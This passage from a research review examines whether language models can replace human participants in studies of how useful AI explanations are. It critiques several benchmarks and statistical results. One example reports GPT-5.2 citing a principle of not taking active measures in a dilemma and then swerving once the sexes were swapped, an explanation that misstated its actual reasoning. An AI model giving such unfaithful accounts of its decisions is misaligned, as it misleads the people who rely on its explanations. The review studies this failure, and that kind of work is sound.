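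Individual model predictions matched people's poorly. GPT-3.5-turbo and the volunteers chose the same answer on 60% of questions before the explanations and 59% after them. GPT-4.1's agreement with the volunteers averaged 57% both times, and random guessing would give 50%. The models and people also improved on different types of question. People improved most, by six points, on questions with added background facts. GPT-4.1 improved by only about one point on those questions because it already got about 96% of them right without the explanations. However, with only 100 human predictions per type of question, the six-point gain could easily be due to chance.

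### ConSim and concept-based explanations

Language models can also replace users when the explained model is a classifier that can't generate explanations of its own predictions. A concept-based explanation describes such a classifier through patterns in its internal activity, called concepts. It lists the words that activate each concept most and measures how much the concept counts towards each class. For example, a classifier that predicts people's occupations from their biographies might have a concept labelled "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" that counts towards "dentist".

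*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used language models to compare ways of extracting these concepts. The predictor first reads a description of the task, with or without a list of the important concepts for each class. It may then study examples with the classifier's outputs. Finally, it predicts the outputs for new texts without any explanation in view, similar to the test Pruthi and colleagues gave their student models. The study covered 24,560 combinations of dataset, classifier, extraction method and prompt for about $7 in GPT-4o-mini fees, a scale that would be impractical with people.

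Non-negative matrix factorisation, which builds each internal state by adding parts without subtracting any, ranked first overall. Principal component analysis and singular value decomposition ranked below giving no explanation. GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini models produced nearly the same ranking.

Poché and colleagues did not run their test with people. They rely for its validity on the study in which Bombassei De Bona and colleagues had language models repeat a SafeLimit experiment. That experiment compared sentences about drinking and driving, which are very unlike weighted lists of words. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no actual proof" that people would produce a similar ranking. The agreement between GPT-4o-mini and Gemini doesn't prove this either, for the same reason that agreement among student models doesn't.

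Poché and colleagues' results also cast doubt on what the test measures. When the predictor, GPT-4o-mini, saw the real class names, none of the prompts with explanations did measurably better than those without. Explanations clearly helped only after the researchers replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0". They suspect that GPT-4o-mini had been classifying the texts itself and ignoring the concepts.

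### Predictors that already resemble the explained model

A predictor can score well by answering the question on its own and assuming that the explained model will give the same answer. Two models that each get 90% of yes/no questions right will agree on 82% of them if their mistakes are unrelated, and on more if they make the same mistakes. Similar training data makes shared mistakes likely. A person may not share the model's mistakes, and would then need the explanation more to predict its answers.

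*ConSim*'s first author and others tested this in 2026 in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They used predictors with up to about 15 billion parameters and added two kinds of explanation, highlighted words and written reasons. In their test sets, the classifier was right on half the texts and wrong on the other half. A predictor that always gave the correct label would therefore score 50%. Yet on several datasets, predictors that saw only the task description and the class names scored above 70%. If a is the share of the classifier's correct outputs that the predictor matches, and b is the share of its errors,

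0.5a + 0.5b > 0.7.

Since a can't exceed 1, b must be above 0.4, so the predictors reproduced more than 40% of the classifier's mistakes without seeing any of its outputs.

Explanations added little to this. Three of the four predictors gained slightly from them, while Llama-3.1-8B did worse with them. Some gains were statistically significant but small compared with the variation between settings. For texts about dentists, physicians and surgeons, one extraction method gave the sensible dentist concept quoted above, while another gave "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as evidence against "dentist". Both methods had the same average score, 71.2%. Telling the predictor to simulate the classifier generally lowered its scores.

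The clearest gains came on a dataset of emotions with labels that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance. Predictors did worse there without explanations, which left explanations more room to help. Hiding the class names does not solve the problem, because explanations can then score well through label leakage, by revealing which class each code stands for. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* does not conclude that predictors ignore explanations, because the results could also mean that many explanations contained little new information for the predictor.

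Resemblance inflates precision, because precision counts correct answers that the predictor would have given without the explanation. It tends to shrink the explanation gain, because the predictor already scores close to its maximum without the explanation. *ConSim*'s tests with real class names may therefore underestimate how much a concept would help someone who knows less than GPT-4o-mini.

### Controls that separate resemblance from information

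Testing the predictor with and without the explanation removes the most obvious part of the problem. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) both do this, giving the predictor the original question, the model's answer and the new question each time, and adding the explanation only the second time. Agreement that comes only from the two models' resemblance counts in both scores, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. But the predictor might also fill in the same unstated assumptions as the explained model when it reads the explanation, which would raise only the second score.

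A predictor from another model family is less likely to share the explaining model's assumptions, although different companies' models learn from much of the same text. Shuffling the explanations gives each predictor one written for a different question. If scores still rise, the predictor was responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content. Shuffling would be especially informative for Hong and Roth's language models, which gained mostly by guessing more often.

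None of the four studies in the table reports a plain shuffle in its main experiments, but two changed the explanations in other ways.

| Study | No-explanation baseline | Predictor from another family | Changed explanations | Human predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Zhong and colleagues | no | no | reasons for the answer the model had not chosen | yes, on StrategyQA |
| Poché and colleagues | yes | yes | no | no |
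| Hong and Roth | yes | only for Llama-3.3 | no | yes, 28 |
| Mayne and colleagues | yes | yes, in one analysis | explanations written by another model | no |

Hong and Roth's study provides a rough test of whether resemblance between the student and the explaining model matters, although they did not design it for this. GPT-4.1 gained about 20 points from the reasons that Llama-3.3 gave after answering and about 19 points from those GPT-4 gave, so a shared developer was evidently not necessary for a large gain.

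The most thorough test is by Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They evaluated explanations by 18 language models, mostly on tables of facts such as a patient's age, symptoms and cholesterol. Each related question was another case from the same dataset, differing in at most two facts. To allow for ceiling effects, they divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

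normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

A rise in accuracy from 80% to 86% is a normalised gain of 30%, because it is 6 of the 20 points left to gain. Explanations raised the average accuracy of five predictors for every explained model, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or a normalised gain of 11% to 37%.

Some models, such as Gemma 3 27B, were both predictors and explained models in that average. Mayne and colleagues therefore ran a stricter comparison. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer, and used only predictors from outside both families. The model's own explanations still produced higher normalised gains, 30% to 36%, than the replacements, 28% to 33%. They take the difference, 1.7 to 4.3 points, as evidence that models have some knowledge of their own decision-making.

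The similarity of the two results matters more when choosing a stand-in. The replacement explanations kept about 90% of the gain, even though the models that wrote them had no access to the explained model's reasoning. Most of what the predictors learned must have been about why models in general would give that answer. That information could also help a person, since many people don't know which symptoms a language model treats as signs of heart disease. But a person might miss conclusions that one model easily draws from another's reasons, and Mayne and colleagues did not test people.

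In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. A person who took the principle seriously would probably make the same wrong prediction, so using predictors from several model families may be an easy way to find explanations that mislead people.

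Whether explanations help or hurt prediction can depend on the predictor. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) gave explanations by two Qwen models to five predictors, from the small Gemma-3-12B to the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The original models' explanations did not improve predictions. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves, the new explanations helped the weak predictors and hurt the strong ones. These explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Weak predictors may still have gained because their own predictions were less accurate to begin with. A researcher using only one predictor would therefore accept or reject the trained explanations depending on whether that predictor was weak or strong. The test had no human predictors, so it does not show which conclusion would be right about people.

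## Language models answering as participants in explanation studies

Language models can simulate the participants in an entire explanation study. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues tried this with the first experiments from Celar and Byrne's study. The human results were already published, so each conclusion drawn from the models' answers could be checked against them.

### Seven models repeat the SafeLimit study

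Besides SafeLimit, Celar and Byrne tested an app that judged whether a chemical was safe, a subject few people know much about. For both apps, participants rated how helpful the explanations were, predicted the output for new cases and stated their confidence. For each measure, an analysis of variance tested whether the type of explanation mattered, whether the app mattered, and whether the effect of one depended on the other, which gave nine conclusions for a language model to reproduce.

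The seven models were GPT-4o mini and six open models with between 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. The two best, Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o mini, reproduced six of the nine conclusions. Qwen 2 72B got everything right on prediction. All seven did best on prediction and worst on confidence. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues suggest this may be because a model gives its most probable answer, which is not a measure of certainty. Larger models did not consistently match people better. The large Qwen model did better than the small one, but the large Llama model did worse than its smaller version.

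A model could get a score like this by luck. If each conclusion were a coin toss, a model would match six or more about a quarter of the time, and at least one of seven unrelated models would do so nearly nine times in ten. These odds are a little too high, because the researchers also checked whether the averages differed in the right direction. But one of the prediction results was easy to reproduce, because people predicted equally well with either kind of explanation, and a model that ignored the explanations would also show no difference.

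The models' answers matched people's less closely than their conclusions did. Qwen 2 72B's helpfulness ratings were fairly close to the human ratings, but its accuracy differed more, especially for the chemicals, and its confidence differed most.

In one version of the set-up, each model could see its earlier questions and answers, much as a person remembers the last few cases. In the other, it saw each question without that history, and the researchers put the 16 explained cases in the prompt for it to learn from. The models that could see their earlier answers varied more but tended to match people better.

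Bombassei De Bona and colleagues also had to choose what counts as a participant. They either treated every run of a model as a separate person or averaged several runs into one. Averaging increased the number of matches in 11 of 14 comparisons and left it unchanged in the other three. This does not make an averaged run more like a person, because averaging removes random variation, which makes differences more likely to be statistically significant. A researcher who averages enough runs can make almost any difference significant, and the human study does not indicate how many runs to average.

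### Five human studies and fourteen models

Bombassei De Bona and colleagues acknowledge that a single human study with two similar types of explanation is a narrow test. Kenny and colleagues adapted five human studies and ran 14 models on them, nine from OpenAI and Anthropic and five open ones. They compared each model's ranking of the conditions by score with the ranking in the human results. The table gives the average correlation over the 14 models, which is 0.65 across the five tasks.

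| Task | What people did | What the models did | Conditions | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | learned to predict a drink-driving app | predicted an invented outcome for 300 cases | 3 | 0.71 |
| Reliance | judged people's incomes, with or without an AI's advice | judged 416 census records | 3 | 0.67 |
| Engagement | rated how likely they were to see a recommended film | rated the same for an unnamed film | 6 | 0.76 |
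| Model improvement | edited the training data of a medical classifier | edited such data in five attempts | 3 | 0.57 |
| Loan advice | rated plans for reversing a loan refusal | rated 200 such plans | none | 0.51 |

The human ranking of explanations by how well they teach (counterfactual, then causal, then the outcome only) comes from Warren and colleagues' SafeLimit experiment. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues used Celar and Byrne's study instead, so the two model studies draw on different human participants. The two human studies are still closely related, since they cover the same subject, test the same two types of explanation and share Byrne as an author.

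Language models have probably read the formula behind SafeLimit, so Kenny and colleagues replaced it with an invented one. Each case has two yes/no features, X1 and X2, and three positive quantities, X3 to X5. The outcome is 1 when the following score reaches 4.71:

X1 + X2 + 1.2 ln X3 + ln X4 + 1.5 X5 + 0.1 X1 ln X3 + 0.1 X2 ln X4.

The models received five example cases with their outcomes, but not the formula. One case had the values 0, 0, 2.25, 1.71 and 1.09, which give a score of about 3.1 and an outcome of 0. In the causal condition, a sentence named one feature as part of the reason for the outcome. In the counterfactual condition, the model also received a copy of the case with X2 switched to 1. That change also raises X4 to 4.65 and X5 to 1.20, so the score becomes about 5.5 and the outcome 1.

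Eight of the 14 models reproduced the human order exactly, and only Gemma 3 27B had a negative correlation. But the counterfactual condition gave the models ten labelled cases instead of five, so they may simply have benefited from more data. Hiding the subject also kept the models from using the everyday knowledge of drinking that the human participants brought to the task.

In the reliance test, models judged whether people in census records earned more than $50,000. They worked alone, with an AI's advice and the weight of each feature, or with the advice and two similar past cases. The advice was right 62.5% of the time. In the human study, by Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), people did best with similar cases and worst with feature weights. All 14 correlations with the human ranking of the three conditions were positive, but nine were exactly 0.5, which means the model swapped one neighbouring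 pair. The condition without explanations also had no advice, so comparing it with the other two can't separate the effect of an explanation from that of the advice.

The same human study had a second version in which people guessed occupations from short biographies. The models were so accurate without help that explanations could improve their scores only a little. Kenny and colleagues left this version out of the main results and advise caution with text classification generally. A researcher could spot this ceiling effect without any human data by checking the model's accuracy without explanations.

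The engagement task is based on Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl (2000), who tested 21 ways of explaining a film recommendation. Their materials are lost, so Kenny and colleagues used the six conditions described in the published article, one of them without an explanation. Five of the six human averages lie between 4.93 and 5.25 on a seven-point scale, and the sixth is 3.94. All 14 models had positive correlations with the human results, from 0.41 to 0.90. A random order of six conditions reaches 0.77 only about one time in 20, so a high correlation here is less likely to be due to chance than one based on three conditions. GPT-4o could not reliably reproduce the original article's ratings when asked, but it may still have seen them in training.

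The loan-advice score measures whether models are more willing to follow plans that require less change, not whether they agree with people. Kenny and colleagues lacked the original materials, so they used German credit records to generate 200 plans, such as asking for a smaller loan or building up savings. They measured the amount of change by adding up the numeric changes, in standard deviations, plus one for every category changed. In the original study, by Tominaga and colleagues (2024), people's willingness was only moderately linked to the amount of change. A model with a correlation of 0.76 may therefore be less like those people than a model with 0.5, yet it contributes more to the average.

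### Where two Claude models went wrong

The model-improvement task comes from a human study by Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in which 70 healthcare professionals each used one of three dashboards to improve a classifier. One dashboard showed statistics about the training data, another showed which features the classifier relied on, and a hybrid showed both. The hybrid group achieved significantly higher accuracy than the other two.

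The language models got the same kinds of information and tried to improve a classifier that predicts diabetes from eight measurements. In each of five attempts, a model chose which measurements to keep and which ranges of training records to exclude. The researchers retrained the classifier, reported its accuracy on 116 records, and kept the best of the five results. They repeated this with up to 100 different splits of the data.

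Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Claude 4.8 Opus both scored −0.5 on model improvement, though both had reproduced the human order exactly on teaching and reliance. With three conditions, a score of −0.5 means the hybrid was not the model's best condition, so a researcher who relied on either model would have chosen the wrong dashboard. The confidence intervals for both scores run from −1 to about 0.5, so more runs might have changed the result.

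Kenny and colleagues had a language model review a sample of 420 fourth attempts for mistakes. The models being tested misread the numbers or rules in the prompt in about 21% of these attempts and misused the results of earlier attempts in 16%. These mistakes do not explain the two negative scores, since both Claude models misread numbers no more often than average and used earlier results accurately more often than average.

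Noise in the accuracy scores is a more likely explanation. Of the 40 reviewed attempts that beat the model's previous best, 19 got exactly one more of the 116 records right. Keeping the best of five attempts adds to the problem because it rewards a lucky attempt as much as a good one.

### How much the rank agreement shows

Three of the five tasks have only three conditions, so a random order scores 0.5 or better half the time. Thirteen of the 14 models reached 0.5 on teaching, all 14 on reliance, and 12 on model improvement. If the models were independent, luck could not plausibly explain these results. But nine of them come from two companies, and all of them were trained on much of the same text. If they were so alike that they amounted to a single model, random orders would reach 0.5 on all three tasks one time in eight. The actual degree of dependence is somewhere between these two cases.

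Kenny and colleagues also treat the human order as fixed. Their intervals show how much a correlation would vary if the model answered again, but not if different people took part. In the teaching study, the human averages are only 2.2 and 2.4 points apart, and neither difference is significant. Suppose the gap between any two groups has a standard error of 2 points, which fits the published significance tests. Even if the true gaps were those observed, a new sample of people would reproduce the full order only about three times in four. A perfect score on this task might therefore partly reflect luck in the original human sample.

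Collecting more answers from the models can't solve this. With 100 answers per condition, the models recovered about 93% of the pairwise orders found in their full data, and with 300 about 97%. These figures measure how quickly a model's order stabilizes, and that order may differ from the human one.

Ranking the conditions by how much information they provide would have predicted the human order about as well as the models did. On teaching, this ranking matches the human order exactly. On model improvement, the hybrid comes first, so the correlation is at least 0.5. On reliance, the correlation is also 0.5 if two similar cases count as more information than a set of feature weights. The average over the three tasks is then at least 0.67, compared with 0.65 for the 14 models. These tasks therefore can't show whether a model uses explanations as people do or just benefits from more information.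 Explanations that add information but make people perform worse would be a sharper test, and the SHAP scores in Chen, Johnson and colleagues' furniture study may be an example.

Success on one task was also a poor predictor of success on another. The eight models that matched the human order exactly on teaching averaged 0.44 on model improvement, while the other six averaged 0.75. GPT-5 mini had the highest overall score (0.88), but it may not lead in a new study, because it is the best of 14 models on the same five tasks.

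The evidence is better for large differences between conditions. Kenny and colleagues listed 26 pairs of conditions from four of the studies and counted how many models ordered each pair as people did. More models tended to match people on pairs with larger human differences (a correlation of 0.54), as the earlier condition on calibration errors would suggest. There were no pairs with large differences on which most models failed to match people. The film study supplies 14 of the 26 pairs, including five with an explanation that people liked much less than the rest. That explanation scored one point below no explanation, so models can apparently detect when people dislike an explanation.

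However, an explanation can put people off a film without misleading them. The engagement and loan-advice tasks both measure what people say they would do. Without these two tasks, the average is 0.65, the same as the overall average, but the result then depends on three tasks with three conditions each.

### Ratings and performance

The SafeLimit studies found that people's opinions of an explanation don't always match their accuracy when using it, so a model might predict the opinions without predicting the accuracy. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* They recruited 38 people and collected 38 runs each from GPT-4o and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. All participants, human and model, saw the measurements of six iris flowers and decided which of two species each belonged to. For each flower,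 they were given LIME weights, similar flowers with their predicted species, or no explanation. They also rated each explanation on five statements, such as whether they trusted it.

People and both models gave clearly lower ratings when there was no explanation, so the models' ratings would have been enough to show whether people would welcome one. The models agreed less with people on which explanation was better. People rated LIME explanations and explanations using similar flowers about equally on all five statements, while GPT-4o rated them significantly differently on all five and the Mistral model on four.

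Explanations improved people's accuracy but made no significant difference to GPT-4o's, likely because the prompt included the average measurements of each species and GPT-4o could probably classify the flowers without an explanation. The reported test statistic for GPT-4o, F = 1.00, is what the formula gives if one run differs from an otherwise constant score. GPT-4o nevertheless rated the explanations as much more useful than having none, in agreement with people's ratings.

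The Mistral model's accuracy did depend on the explanations, but unlike people's, it differed significantly between LIME explanations and explanations that showed similar flowers. Wang and colleagues conclude that language models can assess how people perceive explanations but can't yet replace people.

*XAI-Arena* reports higher agreement, but it measured only ratings. Forty-eight people and GPT-5.4 rated explanations of predictions about whether a telephone customer would leave. The main comparison uses four text explanations, each rated on eight qualities such as clarity and actionability. Across the resulting 32 pairs of average ratings, the correlation between the people and the model is 0.693.

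This correlation is weak evidence that the model can tell a good explanation from a bad one. Across its full set of ratings, GPT-5.4 gave explanations an average of 5.7 out of 7 for clarity but only 2.9 for actionability. Someone who knew only that explanations tend to be clearer than they are actionable could get a good correlation over the 32 pairs without distinguishing any explanation from another. To choose among explanations, a researcher needs to compare them on one quality at a time. *XAI-Arena* also reports a correlation for each quality, based on only four explanations. These range from 1.0 for simplicity and transparency, through 0.39 for clarity, to −0.89 for actionability, where GPT-5.4 nearly reversed the human order. With only four points, all of these correlations are unreliable, including the high ones.

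In *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Domnich, Välja and colleagues had 206 people rate 30 counterfactual explanations on eight qualities, including feasibility, trust and overall satisfaction. They then grouped the ratings into three classes and tested whether language models could predict them. The models predicted the correct class up to 63% of the time without training on the human ratings, and up to 85% after training on some of them.

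Some of the explanations were deliberately poor, such as those that recommended changing an unchangeable feature like age and those that gave contradictory advice. Recognising these is easier than choosing between three reasonable explanation tools. Participants' ratings of most qualities were also correlated, which suggests that they judged each explanation as a whole, so predicting eight ratings is less impressive than it sounds. No participant had to use an explanation for a task. A model trained on these ratings could replace a satisfaction questionnaire, but there is no evidence that it could predict explanation gain.

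### People vary more than runs of a model

A study of people measures differences within and between them. Kenny and colleagues write this as

total variance = average variance within a person + variance between people's averages.

Answers in a human study vary because the same person might answer differently on another day and because people differ in expertise and attention. Running one model many times with the same prompt produces only the first kind of variation. Researchers can add the second by varying the prompt to represent different people.

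Wang and colleagues' results show how little GPT-4o's answers can vary between runs. Their F statistics compare differences between explanation types with differences among the participants who rated the same type. These statistics ranged from 22 to 29 for people and from 5,036 to 6,071 for GPT-4o. The rating scale had only five points, so even if GPT-4o had given one explanation type the lowest possible average and the others the highest, an F of 5,036 would mean that its runs had a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points. GPT-4o's 38 runs therefore gave nearly the same ratings for each explanation type, unlike a sample of 38 people.

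A human study planned with simulated participants may be too small if the model's answers vary less than people's. The number of people needed to detect a difference of a given size grows with the square of the standard deviation of their answers. If the standard deviation of people's ratings is five times that of a model's, a human study needs 25 times as many participants as the simulation would suggest. A simulated study will also find significant differences that a human study of the same size would miss.

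Researchers often try to restore the missing variation by telling the model to play different people. In *XAI-Arena*, GPT-5.4 rated explanations as a machine-learning developer, a data scientist, a manager and a non-technical end user. The role accounted for about 71% of the variance in its simplicity ratings, and the explanation method for about 19%. Roles can therefore create a lot of variation, but the comparison with humans averaged over the four roles, so it doesn't show whether real managers or end users differ in the same way. Models have particular difficulty playing someone who knows less than they do.

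Small changes in wording seem to matter less. Kenny and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on the invented teaching task, replacing one to five words in each prompt with near-synonyms. The most common answer stayed the same for 148 of 150 combinations of question and condition, but the share of questions answered with "1" fell by 3.3 points in the causal condition. That is more than the 2.2-point human gap between causal and counterfactual explanations, although a change in the share of answers isn't the same as a change in accuracy. The test covered only one model and one task, and larger changes to a prompt, such as adding memory or a role, do alter the results.

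### Simulated users and thirty editors

Evidence from outside explanation research points the same way. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, tested systems that learn how a person likes summaries to be written. Participants edited summaries to suit an audience, such as children watching television. One system, in-context learning, used the participant's last five edits as examples for the next summary. Another, rolling preferences, kept a list of preferences inferred from the edits and updated it each time, while a third did not learn preferences at all. The better a system learned a participant's preferences, the less editing its summaries should have needed.

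When GPT-4o was the participant, both learning systems did better than the third system after a single edit, then stopped improving. When people were the participants, only rolling preferences produced a significant improvement between the first and last summaries. A researcher relying on the simulation would have recommended either learning system, but the human results support at most one.

Gröner and Chiou don't trust even that result. The people using rolling preferences seemed tired, and all of them appeared to have only cut sentences. Groups had only 8 to 13 people, and the researchers had excluded 34 of the 64 who finished, 18 for working implausibly fast and 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged. The study is weak evidence about which system is better, but good evidence that simulated participants behave differently from paid ones, since GPT-4o did not rush through the task or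 cut a few sentences just to finish.

GPT-4o's edits also differed from people's. Its versions for children averaged 157 tokens, compared with 88 for people's. It used less varied vocabulary but wrote text that scored higher for readability. When the prompt didn't first ask whether the summary needed changes, it rewrote too readily. Simulated participants like these could make an explanation that requires effort look better than it is, because they will read and use all of it, whereas many people would skip to the answer. They could also make an explanation look worse than it is, if people would have corrected only what mattered to them.

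Other comparisons have found closer agreement between models and people. Gröner and Chiou cite studies in which language models matched people's responses in economic games, film choices, moral judgements and political surveys. Simulations commonly get the direction of an effect right but its size wrong. Kenny and colleagues cite a large replication of psychology experiments in which GPT-4 also reproduced the main rankings. These findings are a reason to take the agreement in Kenny and colleagues' own benchmark seriously, even though it had few conditions.

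Individuals are much harder to simulate than averages. Gröner and Chiou cite work in which GPT-4 failed to reproduce particular people's answers to psychological questionnaires, even when given extensive biographical information about them. Rahman and colleagues had the same problem when they gave GPT-4o the beliefs of each participant in their COVID-19 debates. Researchers using a simulated study might identify the explanation that works best on average and still be wrong about which people it helps.

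## How memory, attention and shortcuts differ between models and people

People in explanation studies learn from very few examples. Workers in the furniture-price study had 15 practice items, SafeLimit participants studied 16 cases, and the crowdworkers who learned from highlighted movie reviews had 40. Student models train on thousands, and a language model with 16 cases in its prompt can still use all of them when it answers the last question. Differences like this make a stand-in's gain from explanations larger or smaller than a person's, and researchers can often predict which.

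### What people can hold and what models can store

A large training set can make a student's explanation gain either too low or too high as an estimate of what people would gain. A student that has seen thousands of the teacher's outputs may have little left to learn from explanations, which is why the best gain in Pruthi and colleagues' question-answering task shrank to zero with 16,000 examples. A person who has seen 40 examples has much more left to learn, so the student's gain may understate how much a good explanation could help people. But a student can also learn a pattern that shows up only across thousands of highlighted reviews, such as the teacher's slight tendency to overrate certain adjectives. A person with 40 reviews would not see enough cases to notice it, so here the student's gain overstates the benefit to people.

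The number of examples explains only part of the difference between models and people. With LIME scores, Chen and colleagues' agent answered 92.9% of the furniture questions correctly after four training items, while workers managed 69.4% after 15. The network went over its training items 1,000 times, but a worker saw each item once. The workers had already reached 66.6% during practice, so they barely improved afterwards. If some of them understood the scores early and others never did, more practice would not have closed the gap.

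Prompted language models have a different advantage, which is that they can look back at cases in the prompt. When Bombassei De Bona and colleagues repeated the SafeLimit study with models, one version of the prompt contained all 16 explained cases, while the human participants had to rely on memory. An explanation may be valuable to a person partly because it replaces many cases with one sentence, such as that drinking on an empty stomach raises the reading. A recipient that can look up every case has less use for that sentence. Studies that use such models as stand-ins will probably understate how useful explanations are to people when they spare memory, and overstate it when they burden memory.

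Most of the evidence concerns information load. Before their study of furniture prices, Chen and colleagues ran pilots in which items had three or more features. People struggled, probably from information overload, so the final study used only height and length. Chen and colleagues report no pilot scores, so it is unclear how steeply accuracy fell. A third feature gives an agent only two more input numbers, the feature's value and its importance score. In the income task, Chen and colleagues' agents handled eleven attributes per person and still scored 100% with LIME.

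Reducing the features to two made the human study possible, but it means the study found agreement between agents and workers about LIME on items small enough for people to handle. Many real cases are larger, like the online purchases with 112 features that the fraud analysts reviewed. Chen and colleagues don't say how much researchers should discount an agent's score in such cases.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) found in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* that some kinds of complexity slow people down much more than others. Their explanations were sets of rules about which food or medicine suits an alien, a subject nobody has prior knowledge of. One rule might be that an alien who is calm, or who is nodding in sunny weather, wants either spices or both vegetables and grains. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, check one, or work out whether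 it would still suit the alien after one fact changed. The table gives the extra seconds people needed to reach a correct answer.

| Change to the rules | Medicines | Foods |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more item in each rule's outcome | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more repetition of a condition | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| One more new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Concepts defined by name instead of written out inside the rules | 13.0 | 7.9 |

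New concepts slowed people down the most. Length had smaller effects, which remained significant in only one of the two subject areas after correction for multiple tests, and repetition had no significant effect. People were faster with fewer, longer lines than with named concepts that broke long rules into short ones, though one might expect the shorter rules to help.

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. The instructions put accuracy first and speed second, so people seem to have taken the time they needed. An agent's accuracy should hardly change either, because, as Chen and colleagues point out, rule sets like these contain everything a reader needs for a perfect score. Judged by accuracy, all the rule sets would look equally good for both the agent and people, although one set might take people 20 seconds longer to use than another. Under a time limit, like the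 45 seconds that contractors had to check a maths solution, the slower set would lead to more mistakes.

Lage and colleagues also excluded 533 of the 900 people they recruited, nearly all for failing the practice questions, because many were rushing through the tasks to get paid. The accuracy figures therefore describe only the 367 who had shown they could use the rules. A stand-in that matched these participants might still be a poor match for the full 900.

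More information can also make people less accurate. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked people to price New York apartments with the help of a linear machine-learning model, which multiplied an apartment's features by fixed weights and added up the results. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its weights or only its prediction. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment. Both versions gave the same rounded predictions for all the ordinary apartments, so for those apartments the groups differed only in how the model looked on screen.

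In the first experiment, 998 people had a model's help and, after ten practice apartments, guessed what it would predict for new ones. People who saw two weights made the smallest errors, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected. People who saw eight weights made the largest errors, larger than those of people who saw none. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, but they found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with 750 new people and lower apartment prices.

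An agent that can multiply and add could calculate the model's prediction exactly from either two or eight weights. It would score equally well with both, and much better than with no weights, so the eight weights would appear to help even though they made people do worse. Kenny and colleagues' benchmark had no test like this, in which extra information makes people do worse.

### Reading an explanation is a choice for people

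Attention regularisation penalises a student model when it doesn't attend to highlighted words. Fernandes and colleagues gave this penalty a weight of 5 for attention-based highlights, compared with 1 for predicting the teacher's output. People face no such penalty and can skip an explanation.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people decide whether to read an explanation by weighing the effort against what they stand to gain. To test this, they asked participants which of four exits a maze led to. Participants had help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time, roughly as often as people working alone (83.5%). Some saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw the path it had taken. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who followed the path could see the mistake.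 The experiments measured overreliance, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accepted.

| What people compared | Maze size | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path or answer only | 10 × 10 and 25 × 25 | no clear difference |
| Highlighted path or answer only | 50 × 50 | lower with the path |
| Path in written directions or highlighted path | 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 | higher with written directions |
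| Path that turned blue after crossing a wall | 50 × 50 | no wrong answers accepted |
| Bonus of 50 cents or 1 cent per correct maze | 50 × 50 | lower with 50 cents |

The estimates in the table appear to be differences in log-odds, since one interval runs up to 154 and a difference in percentage points cannot exceed 100. On that reading, the odds of accepting a wrong answer in the largest mazes were about 5.7 times as high without the highlighted path as with it (e to the power 1.74), with an interval from 2.4 to 16. The larger bonus cut the odds by a factor of about 2.5. The result for the blue path comes from only 15 people, who each saw three wrong answers. They accepted none of the 45, which is compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to about 6%, even if the answers were independent.

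The written directions ("left, up, right" and so on) described the same path as the highlighted line, but people who got them accepted wrong answers about as often as people who got no explanation. An agent trained on mazes with either version could learn to trace the path and find the wall, so its score would probably rise with both. The score would then overstate how much the directions help people, many of whom evidently did not follow them to the end.

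A stand-in that solves mazes well could also understate how much people gain from a highlighted path. A short computer program solves a 50 × 50 maze without help, so the path couldn't improve its answers. For people, the path reduced overreliance compared with the answer alone only at this size, because smaller mazes are easy enough to check without it.

Vasconcelos and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why explanations did not reduce overreliance in earlier studies, where checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For instance, reading an AI's argument about a passage takes about as long as reading the passage. The reasoning is plausible, but the maze explanations were unusually easy to check because every error showed up as a path through a wall. A list of feature weights doesn't make errors visible in this way, even if it is easy to read.

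The effect of the bonus shows that people's scores depend on what a correct answer is worth to them, so the gain from an explanation isn't a fixed amount that a model could match. A study of crowdworkers paid a flat $4 may be a poor guide to how much the same explanation would help a clinician with a patient's health at stake. In their last experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues estimated how much money 76 people would give up for an explanation. People valued explanations more when the maze was harder and when the explanation was easier to follow, and an agent's accuracy doesn't measure either preference.

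Reading an explanation can also take attention away from the case itself. The last item in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' first experiment was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced it because it added $350,000 for every bathroom and didn't account for the lack of bedrooms. People who saw the model's weights gave estimates closer to this inflated price than people who didn't, even though the weights showed why the price was so high.

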